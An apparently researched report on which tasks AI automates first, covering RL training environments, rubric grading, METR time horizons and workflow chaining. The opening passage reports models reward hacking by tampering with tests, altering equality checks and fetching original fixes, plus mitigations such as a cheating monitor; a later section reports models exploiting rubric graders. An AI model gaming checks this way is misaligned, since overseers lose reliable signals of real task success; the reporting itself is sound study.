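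Many of the remaining issues were too vague to answer (such as "fix things"), so a second AI agent rewrote the poor ones to match what the tests checked. Microsoft AI also had models generate new problems and tests for projects that ran properly but had unusable issues or tests.

Models also find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Microsoft AI found three main kinds: searching the internet for the original fix, retrieving it from the project's stored history, and tampering with the tests. The team cut or restricted internet access, deleted the later history, hid the new tests until grading, and restored any test files the model had altered. Some methods still worked, such as changing how the program decides that two values are equal, so the team also used a language model to watch for cheating. A check that seems adequate to a person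 may fail over hundreds of thousands of attempts by a model that is rewarded for exploiting any weakness in it.

Trained this way, and also on mathematics, science and competition programming, MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software projects. It was not trained on worked reasoning from other models before it began practising, so much of its reasoning skill must come from practice.

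A market has grown up around such tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies selling "environments", simulated workplaces where models practise. Some hire programmers to copy shopping and food delivery websites for about $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that a shortage of realistic environments would soon hold AI back. They compared training in the environments of that time to learning software engineering with no internet access and at most two colleagues. They blame these poor environments for the narrow abilities of models trained by reinforcement learning, and expect richer ones to produce more general ability. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it has an interest in the argument. The shortage may not last, since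 Microsoft AI has generated over 150 simulated workplaces, with 130,000 tasks, from descriptions in plain English.

### What AI does in software in late 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people have checked for fairness, rose quickly. The model that Wei and colleagues trained solved 41.0% in February 2025, then the best reported result for a medium-sized model. By April 2026 the best score overall had reached 78.4%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

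Adoption has followed closely. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as the 2024 average. The figures are from a filing with the US securities regulator, reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). AI companies are probably well ahead of everyone else. The EconoTimes article cites a survey by the software firm Sonar in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

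These percentages measure who writes the code, and Google's engineers still approve what AI produces. Writing code is one task in the job, and AI does much less of some of the others. In the month when Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Fiona Fung, who manages two of Anthropic's coding products, told a podcast in June 2026 that "Coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*).

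Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide the best evidence on where the bottleneck moved. They followed 718 companies through 300 million records of work, including code changes, task lists and calendars. Because the companies adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare recent adopters with companies that had not yet adopted them. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not carry over fully to software output or employment. With AI agents, which carry out a whole coding task by themselves, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

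That is to be expected if automatic tests cover only part of what makes code good. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that project maintainers accepted 83.8% of the pull requests that agents had helped to write, compared with 91.0% of those by people. The maintainers rejected the agents' work mostly because of the project's circumstances, such as already having another solution or the change being too large, rather than because of faulty code. Models have improved a great deal since then, but getting better at programming does not give them information about what the maintainers have already decided.

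### Software work with no cheap test

If verifiability determines which tasks AI automates first, then AI should lag in the parts of software work that are hard to check, even though the same people do them on the same computers. Running live systems is a good test case. Engineers release new versions, move databases and deal with failures while customers are using the service.

Dave Beckett (2026) argues in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* that production engineering fails each of Karpathy's conditions. Nobody can reset a live service after a bad decision and try again. Each attempt takes real time and traffic, so a model can't make a million of them. The score is also unclear, since a good decision has to balance speed, cost, data safety and recovery time, and an error may show up only in a later breakdown. The same release can be safe on a quiet day and disastrous during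 a partial outage. In 2017, for example, an Amazon engineer mistyped one input to a routine command and removed far more servers than intended, including some that other parts of Amazon's storage service relied on. The command was dangerous because of the state of the whole system, which no document recorded in full.

Beckett also argues that data alone does not explain which tasks AI automates first, because the shortage of data is partly a result of a lack of ways to check decisions. Companies publish few records of good operating decisions because such records expose weaknesses and give away an advantage, but also because there is no easy way to label a decision as good.

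AI tools have made headway in operations work where the result can be checked. Beckett's examples are forecasting how much capacity a service will need, speeding up database queries and comparing access rules. Engineers can also create a partial check by releasing a change to a small share of users and comparing error rates before going further. Beckett's essay argues from experience, without measurements, and its case against simulating live systems rests on the cost, which may fall. But it makes a testable prediction that AI will take over these measurable tasks well before it handles a whole outage alone.

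Deciding what to build is harder still to check. Erdil and colleagues note that it is easy to grade whether a change passes a good set of tests, but much harder to grade whether a model has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want, written code that others can maintain for years, or avoided a choice that will be expensive to reverse. They conclude that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs to have tasks automated and among the last to be automated completely.

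Karpathy ran into the problem with MenuGen, his small app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Users signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payments company. His AI agent matched payments to users by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would lose their credits. The code would run, and it would pass a test that used a single address. Karpathy also finds that models write bloated and awkward code. He suspects this is because nothing in their training rewards elegance, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding such a reward.

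### Grading work that has no answer key

Toner wrote in 2025 that progress depends largely on where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how far the gains from graded work spread to other tasks. Researchers now have partial answers to both questions.

Some office work is fairly easy to grade because it ends in a record that a program can inspect. Microsoft AI's simulated workplaces include customer support, travel booking and inventory management, and its graders check, among other things, whether the database ended up in the right state and whether the model used the right tools. Web page design needs a different check, because a unit test cannot detect an ugly layout. *Beyond Vibe Coding* describes how the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, had an AI agent open each page in a browser and inspect it much as a person would.

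For medical advice or legal analysis, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for what a good answer should contain or avoid. Another model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for not suggesting a drug dose. An answer that advises emergency care and suggests no dose, but asks nothing, scores 7 out of 10. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, and that some of these people are experts hired by AI companies.

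How well this works depends a good deal on the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models re-mark its answers. At regular intervals, they measured the share of points the training grader had just begun to award that all three stronger models rejected. With a weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, as the small model increasingly learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. It got credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims it had only implied, and for mentioning the right topic without making the right point. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb.

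Even the better grader did not solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred those the model gave before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A rubric mostly rewards what an answer includes, and it is hard to list in advance everything an answer should leave out.

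Vague requests are harder to grade. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, found in *QUBRIC* (2026) that open-ended questions produce vague rubrics, and that narrowing the questions tended to introduce invented references. When that happened, no answer could pass, so the model had nothing to learn from. The team instead rewrote each question as a concrete scenario around points supplied by a stronger model. This helps with training, but the model then practises on tidier tasks than the ones people bring to it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a mix of rubrics and exact checks can do better than either alone. Microsoft AI likewise uses exact checks to correct its AI graders, which tend to make answers longer.

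### How far practice carries over

There is clear evidence that practice in one field can improve a model's performance in others. The model that Wei and colleagues trained only on software issues also improved at mathematics, general language understanding and three other kinds of task it had not practised. A version of the same model trained to imitate worked solutions got worse on average. The effect can be one-way. Microsoft AI found that practice on mathematics and science problems helped with software engineering, but practice on software engineering had no effect on mathematics or science. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates how much accuracy is guaranteed when a model trained in one field works in another. Nine of the twelve pairings beat the untrained model. Mathematics was the most useful field to practise in,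 but practice in the other fields did not improve performance in mathematics and sometimes reduced it.

All of those fields have checkable answers, but Toner's question is mainly about work that doesn't. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 requests each, changing only the type of request and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a "reward model", which has learned from human preferences to score any response. The figures below are percentages. For conversation, they are the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

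| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, answers checked by program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics problems, scored by reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation requests, scored by reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, though the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only to about half the level that direct training reached. A program that checks answers does not reward the qualities people want in conversation. Yin and colleagues report that a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better.

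The last row doesn't fit well with Karpathy's claim. A model that practised only conversation, with no answer key, did about as well at mathematics as one that had practised mathematics with an exact check. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise sound reasoning. The model trained with the exact check did better only on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%. But this was a small model trained for about three hours, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the faults of an inexact grader grow as training goes on, so exact checks probably matter more in the long training runs that produce the leading models.

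Toner guessed that developers would find automatic checks for a small proportion of useful work, and that a modest number of hand-picked examples would then be enough for much of the rest. The 2026 results on spillover are broadly consistent with that. But the hand-picked examples also need a grader, and graders for open-ended work are still easy to fool.

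## How the length and openness of reasoning limit automation

A task can be complex in several ways, so the common expectation that AI will take over simple tasks first is ambiguous. A task may have many dependent steps, so that an early mistake spoils everything after it. Its steps may be hard for people, like those of a competition mathematics problem. Or the request may leave out much of what the worker needs to know. A long expenses claim has many steps, but none of them is hard and the receipts supply the information. When a director asks a market research analyst why sales fell in the north, perhaps no single step is very hard, but the analyst has to decide which figures to look at, whom to ask and when to stop.

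Reasoning counts as bounded if it has few steps that depend on earlier ones, the inputs are supplied, and it is clear when the task is finished, even if people find each step hard.

### Ng's one-second rule

In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon after. Spotting a face in a photograph passes this test, but planning an advertising campaign doesn't. The rule of thumb suited the AI of the time, which mostly learned to turn one input into one output, such as a recording into a transcript.

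Ng's article was a poor guide to the next ten years. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints its table of what AI could and could not do, which omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Erdil blames the habit of assuming that future AI will do the same things as present AI, only better. The essay suggests looking instead at how much data is available and what the human brain is especially good at, two of the factors in Schaal's index. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be exposed to AI, because the brain is probably not especially efficient at it. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, had found that occupations requiring scientific skills tended to be less exposed.

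A rough modern equivalent of Ng's cut-off is the longest question a model can answer without first writing out any reasoning, judged by how long the question takes people. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 got half the answers right on questions that take people about three minutes, and the time for the best models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models manage far longer tasks when they write out their reasoning, as they normally can.

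### Why long chains should break

The main argument that longer tasks are harder for AI to automate is that errors compound. Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If a single mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is *p*ⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 90% of the time.

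The same improvement takes a 10-step task only from 90% to 99%. So if errors compound like this, a modest gain in reliability matters little for short tasks but suddenly makes a range of longer ones feasible. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group, calls this pattern "crashing waves". It attributes the underlying idea to a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues and to a debate that year that included Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models.

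Few real tasks work quite like this, because people check and redo things as they go, and AI agents can too. Suppose a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten, and the model then repeats the step. Undetected mistakes fall to about one step in a thousand, and the same model completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Checking the finished result also helps. If a test can recognise a correct answer, five independent attempts with a 37% chance each will produce at least one correct answer 90% of the time. Programmers have many such tests, which helps explain why AI agents can complete long programming tasks.

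The assumption of independent mistakes is also doubtful. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 (released in August 2025) solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours on every attempt, and failed another third on every attempt. Independent mistakes would have spread the failures more evenly across tasks. Success seems to have depended a good deal on whether the model could do the particular task at all, and retrying does not help with tasks it always fails.

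### Measuring tasks in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle, the "50% time horizon". It is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

To calculate an AI agent's time horizon, METR first hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

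METR also defines long tasks fairly strictly. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Such tasks are close to chains of dependent steps, so METR's time horizon is a reasonable, if rough, measure of how long a chain a model can manage.

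The horizons have lengthened very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. METR had so few tasks of that length that the second figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update based on longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

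The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

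The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so a model can progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. One reason may be that tasks can take longer because they involve more repetition or more subtasks, as well as because they are intrinsically harder. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* separates these factors and notes that people, too, become less reliable as tasks get longer.

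### Work that needs judgement

Most of METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic score, unlike most jobs. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

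AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those long horizons directly, so part of the discrepancy may come from converting scores into horizons. But the discrepancy is too large for that to explain all of it, and it fits METR's earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

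### A much flatter curve in everyday text work

The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues covers far more kinds of work and reaches a rather different conclusion about length. They used GPT-4 to select the O\*NET tasks where an LLM could cut the time a task takes by at least 10%, which left 62.6% of the list. Another model turned these into short, realistic assignments. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

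People with experience of each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of the more than 60,000 ratings were that high. Raters judged the answer at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time, and better 27% of the time.

Mertens and colleagues found that a task ten times as long had an acceptance rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, so 60% became roughly 53%. If each step succeeded or failed independently, ten times as many steps of the same kind would have cut a 60% acceptance rate to 0.6% (0.6 to the power of 10). They call their finding a "rising tide", in which AI improves at short and long tasks together.

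They compare their curve with a steeper one fitted to METR's original data. Even that curve, which is four times as steep, implies a fall only from 60% to about 34%, so neither study supports the simple version of the compounding argument.

| | METR | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Text work from most US occupations |
| Source of human times | Timed attempts for most tasks | Workers' estimates |
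| What the AI does | Works through many steps with tools | Writes one answer of up to 700 words |
| Judge | Automatic scoring | A person with experience of the job |
| Effect of a tenfold longer task on a 60% success rate | Falls to about 34% | Falls to about 53% |

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is the likeliest explanation, and their mathematical model shows how that could work. It assumes that a task lasting time *T* contains a number of steps proportional to *T*^γ (gamma), all of which must go right, and that the number of steps an AI model can complete before its first fatal mistake varies. The slope of the curve is then −γ/σ, where σ (sigma) measures how much that number varies. A flat slope can mean that γ is small, so that long tasks have few extra dependent steps. For example, a ten-page staff handbook takes much longer to write than a single page, but an error on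 page two need not ruin page nine. A flat slope can also mean that σ is large, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Subject matter alone explains little of the difference between the MIT study's overall slope of −0.27 and METR's −1.08. METR's tasks were mostly technical, but the MIT study's computing and mathematics tasks had a slope of −0.29, close to its overall figure. The difference probably has more to do with how each team set and judged the work.

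A test can catch a hidden bug that a reader would miss. The MIT raters judged whether a manager would accept a few hundred words, but a plausible answer to a long assignment may contain errors that only show up when someone acts on it. People can also be stricter than automatic scoring. METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when people assessed the whole result.

The MIT assignments also supplied everything the model needed. Each had to fit in about 150 words, and the team had a model reject any that required outside information. Yet half the tasks took people at least 2.75 hours, and a tenth took 25 hours or more. Someone who takes 25 hours to produce a few hundred words has presumably spent much of that time gathering information, which the AI received in the prompt. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work that involves opening files, using software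 or going back and forth with other people, and that assembling the information may be costly in practice.

Two other explanations for the gap look weaker. The workers estimated how long tasks take, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. The shortest tasks in METR's data also seem to explain little, because when they removed those tasks, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

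If a request supplies the inputs and asks for a few hundred words, its length is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it. The field matters somewhat more, with acceptance ranging from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the text side of installation, maintenance and repair. The standard an employer sets matters a great deal. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' acceptance rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%, but an employer who wanted 80% could have relied on them only for tasks of about five minutes or less. Models have improved a good deal since. Because acceptance falls only slowly as tasks get longer, though, the employer's choice of standard will still determine whether AI qualifies for a large number of tasks.

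### Do people give AI the simple tasks first?

Usage records are another way to test the claim that generative AI automates simple tasks first. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each O\*NET task from 1 to 10 on 35 qualities, such as repetition, originality and the consequences of errors. They then compared the scores with each task's share of about four million Claude conversations from the Anthropic Economic Index.

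Tasks with heavier AI use tended to be more creative, more complex and less routine. Use correlated most strongly with idea generation (0.173, where 1 is a perfect match) and information processing (0.157). It correlated negatively with predictable outcomes (−0.135) and frequent repetition (−0.131), and hardly at all with how much social skill a task needed.

These relationships are weak. Squaring the strongest correlation gives 0.03, so the need for ideas accounts for about 3% of the variation in how tasks rank. Use was also concentrated, with 5% of tasks taking up 59% of the conversations, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a few very popular tasks raised the average for complex work. The typical complex task attracted little use. The logs also cover only one company's customers.

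Heavy use can also come from people giving AI only a small part of a complex task. Someone planning a product launch might ask AI for twenty possible names, reject nineteen, and do the rest of the work without it. The records would count that as use of AI for a creative, complex task, though the part AI did was short and easy to specify. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly, suggesting that people hand over the early stages, such as brainstorming and outlining.

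Agarwal and colleagues suggest explanations other than reluctance to automate for the low use of AI in routine work. Older software may already do this work, or firms may automate repetitive tasks by connecting their own systems to a model, which would not appear in chat records. The study is good evidence that AI use does not start with the dullest work and then spread to more interesting work, but the order in which tasks become fully automated could be quite different.

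### Set assignments and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers 44 occupations, is closer to paid work. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one that a professional produced from the same brief. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, did at least as well as the professional 74.9% of the time.

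*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that benchmark results like these had not led to comparable economic effects. It attributes this to a limit on benchmarks generally. Developers want tests that they can run quickly and often, so they choose tasks that are "clean" and close-ended. The GDPval brief already specifies the product and the material to draw on, and in many jobs deciding those things is a good part of the work.

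Perrett and colleagues object to relying on average results. They gave the coding version of GPT-5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition, in which entrants each wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they could not see. They ran the same prompt 20 times. Three of the programs did not run, and five more made extreme errors. Two of those had typical errors of over 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 normally counts as large. Eight programs did about as well as the middling human entries, and none of the 20 matched the best. The mistakes were subtle, such as weighting the sample wrongly.

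This was one model on one task, and the human entrants were PhD-level statisticians who had chosen to compete. An agent that first tried its program on made-up data would probably have noticed an error of that size. The result still matters for automation because someone who runs a program without reading it cares about the worst of the 20 attempts as well as the average. A score like 74.9% measures how often the work was good, not how bad the rest was.

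The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, uses whole projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. At launch, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. GPT-5.2's GDPval result came about two months later, so progress in between explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks. A whole project usually needs several files that fit together, and one unusable part can make the client reject everything. Models have improved so much since the launch that the 2.5% figure is a baseline and doesn't show what they can do now.

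More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's attempts to hand its own work to AI. In the February essay, a staff member tried three tasks on the agents of the time. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for a complicated economic model. The new site worked, but it lacked some features, and many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback totalling about 40 comments, the article still had so many small errors that the staff member would rather have started again.

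The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which is dull work that takes a person about two hours. Claude, working through a web browser, failed at a simple copy and paste. Another agent, ChatGPT Atlas, transferred the main text to one site but made up the footnotes. Epoch AI connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. The essay also cites a METR finding that time horizons for tasks involving visual use of a computer are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. Copying an article takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, and in early 2026 agents were still unreliable at the individual clicks.

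Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise at Epoch AI with six much newer models, using real tasks from the organisation's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of benchmark scores.

### Olympiad problems and test design

Mathematics shows that a task can be very difficult and still be bounded. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the other.

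AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If each line had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, an unchecked 500-line proof would be correct less than 1% of the time. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so mistakes cannot accumulate unnoticed.

AI has remained strong at mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Designing a useful test of AI is more ordinary work, and part of the job for METR's researchers, yet in the November update they found none of the models' designs useful.

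Designing a test is easier for people than solving Olympiad problems, but AI did not master it first. An Olympiad problem has a fixed statement, and any correct proof solves it. A test designer has to decide what is worth measuring, and no program can confirm that the resulting test is useful. Inventing a better way to train AI would fall somewhere in between. Experiments can score each idea, but they cost money, and someone has to decide which idea to try next and when to stop.

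The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Google DeepMind built its two systems for mathematics while METR tested general models. People also translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand, which did part of the work of making them bounded. Both systems failed on the two remaining problems, which were just as fully specified, so a bounded task can still be too hard.

OpenAI divides research between AI and people largely by how well defined the work is. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

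## How a task's place in the value chain changes the order

AI can take over a task in one workflow while people keep doing it in another, because the steps before and after it differ. The order of automation therefore depends on more than training data, checkable results and bounded reasoning, which mostly describe the task itself.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) compares lecturing with tutoring to show how a task's place in the value chain affects who does it. A lecturer preparing a class does background research, writes practice examples and drafts slides. AI can do all three in a row, and the lecturer can check the finished slides once. A private tutor's examples depend on what the student has just got wrong, so using AI would mean stopping to ask for each example and check it. The paper's model is the most developed account of this effect.

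### One check for several steps

The model's five creators, at MIT, Yale and Microsoft, treat production as a fixed sequence of steps. A "step" is what most economists call a task. The firm chooses one of three ways to do each step:

- Manual: a person does it without AI.
- Augmented: AI does it, and a person writes the request and checks the result.
- Automated: AI does it and passes the result straight to the next step, which AI also does, so nobody looks at the result in between.

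"Augmented" is narrower here than usual, because AI does the whole step.

Demirer and colleagues' running example is a data scientist with five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. Suppose the data scientist defines the question, then asks AI for a report. AI finds the data, analyses it and writes a draft, which the data scientist checks and presents. Finding the data and building the analysis are automated, drafting is augmented because the data scientist checks the result, and the first and last steps are manual. The three middle steps form an AI chain, so the job now has three tasks instead of five: defining the question, getting a sound report from the AI, and presenting it.

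Most economic models of automation assign each task by comparative advantage, so AI gets a task only if it can do that task more cheaply than a person. This rule doesn't hold when AI does several steps in a row, because one check covers the whole chain. Adding a step makes the chain more likely to fail but requires no extra check. Giving a step in the middle back to a person takes that person's time and splits the chain, so someone has to check the AI's work in two places.

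### A worked example

In the model, the cost of a chain is the human time it takes:

expected time = time to check the last step ÷ (the success rates of all the steps, multiplied together)

Dividing by the chain's success rate accounts for the worker rerunning a failed chain until it succeeds. A chain that works half the time needs two attempts, and therefore two checks, on average.

In an example with three consecutive steps, each check takes 5 minutes. AI succeeds 90% of the time at the first and third steps and 60% of the time at the middle step. A person can do the middle step in 7 minutes but would be slower than AI at the other two.

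| Arrangement | Human minutes |
|---|---|
| Middle step alone, done by a person | 7 |
| Middle step alone, done by AI | 5 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3 |
| All three steps: AI, then a person, then AI | 5.6 + 7 + 5.6 = 18.1 |
| All three steps: AI alone, then a chain of two | 5.6 + 9.3 = 14.8 |
| All three steps as one chain | 5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 10.3 |

On its own, the middle step should go to the person, who takes 7 minutes against 8.3 for AI. Between two steps that AI does well, it should go to AI, because the full chain takes 10.3 minutes and the split arrangement takes 18.1. AI would have to succeed about 71% of the time to be the faster choice for the step alone, but only 34% of the time within the chain. A firm with this workflow would automate the step several model generations before a firm that does the same step between two meetings.

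Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The step before it is very slow for a person to do and slow to check, but AI almost always gets it right. The step after it is easy to check. Joining the middle step to the later step alone would not save time. Joining all three takes 15.6 units of time instead of 35.4, because the middle step links the slow first step to the easy check at the end. They prove that, however large a person's advantage at a step, there is some set of neighbouring steps for which giving the step to AI takes the least time. They also prove that making AI more reliable at the step or its neighbours never shifts the step back to a person. Both results apply to a step and its two neighbours, with the rest of the workflow held fixed.

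The model assumes, among other things, that AI's own time is free, since many firms pay a flat subscription. A firm that pays per request would add the price of about two attempts to the cost of the chain above. That price is usually small compared with wages.

The assumption that failures are independent is weaker, given METR's finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt.

The model also assumes that a longer chain takes no longer to check. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that it might, and say that chaining would still save time if the extra checking took less time than doing the added step separately. The saving can be smaller than that suggests, because the worker repeats the extra checking on every attempt. If each additional step added 2 minutes to a check in the example above, the full chain would take 18.5 minutes, which is longer than the split arrangement.

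Finally, the model assumes that the check catches every failure. A data scientist who reads a fluent report may not notice that the AI pulled the wrong year's sales figures.

### Scattered steps and sudden changes

The order of the steps can decide whether a firm uses AI at all. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. AI succeeds at an easy step 70% of the time. Checking its work takes 6 minutes, and doing the step by hand takes 8. Counting failed attempts, an easy step on its own would take 8.6 minutes with AI, so people do it by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, people do all four, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are adjacent, one check covers both, so AI does half the workflow and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure score would be the same for both versions.

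Steady improvement in AI can therefore have little effect for a long time and then change several steps at once. Demirer and colleagues trace a workflow with one hard step and one easy step as AI's general quality rises. At first the firm uses no AI. Then it gives AI the easy step and checks the result. When AI can do the hard step about 42% of the time, the firm chains the two steps. The hard step goes from manual to fully automated without a period in which a person checks AI's work on it.

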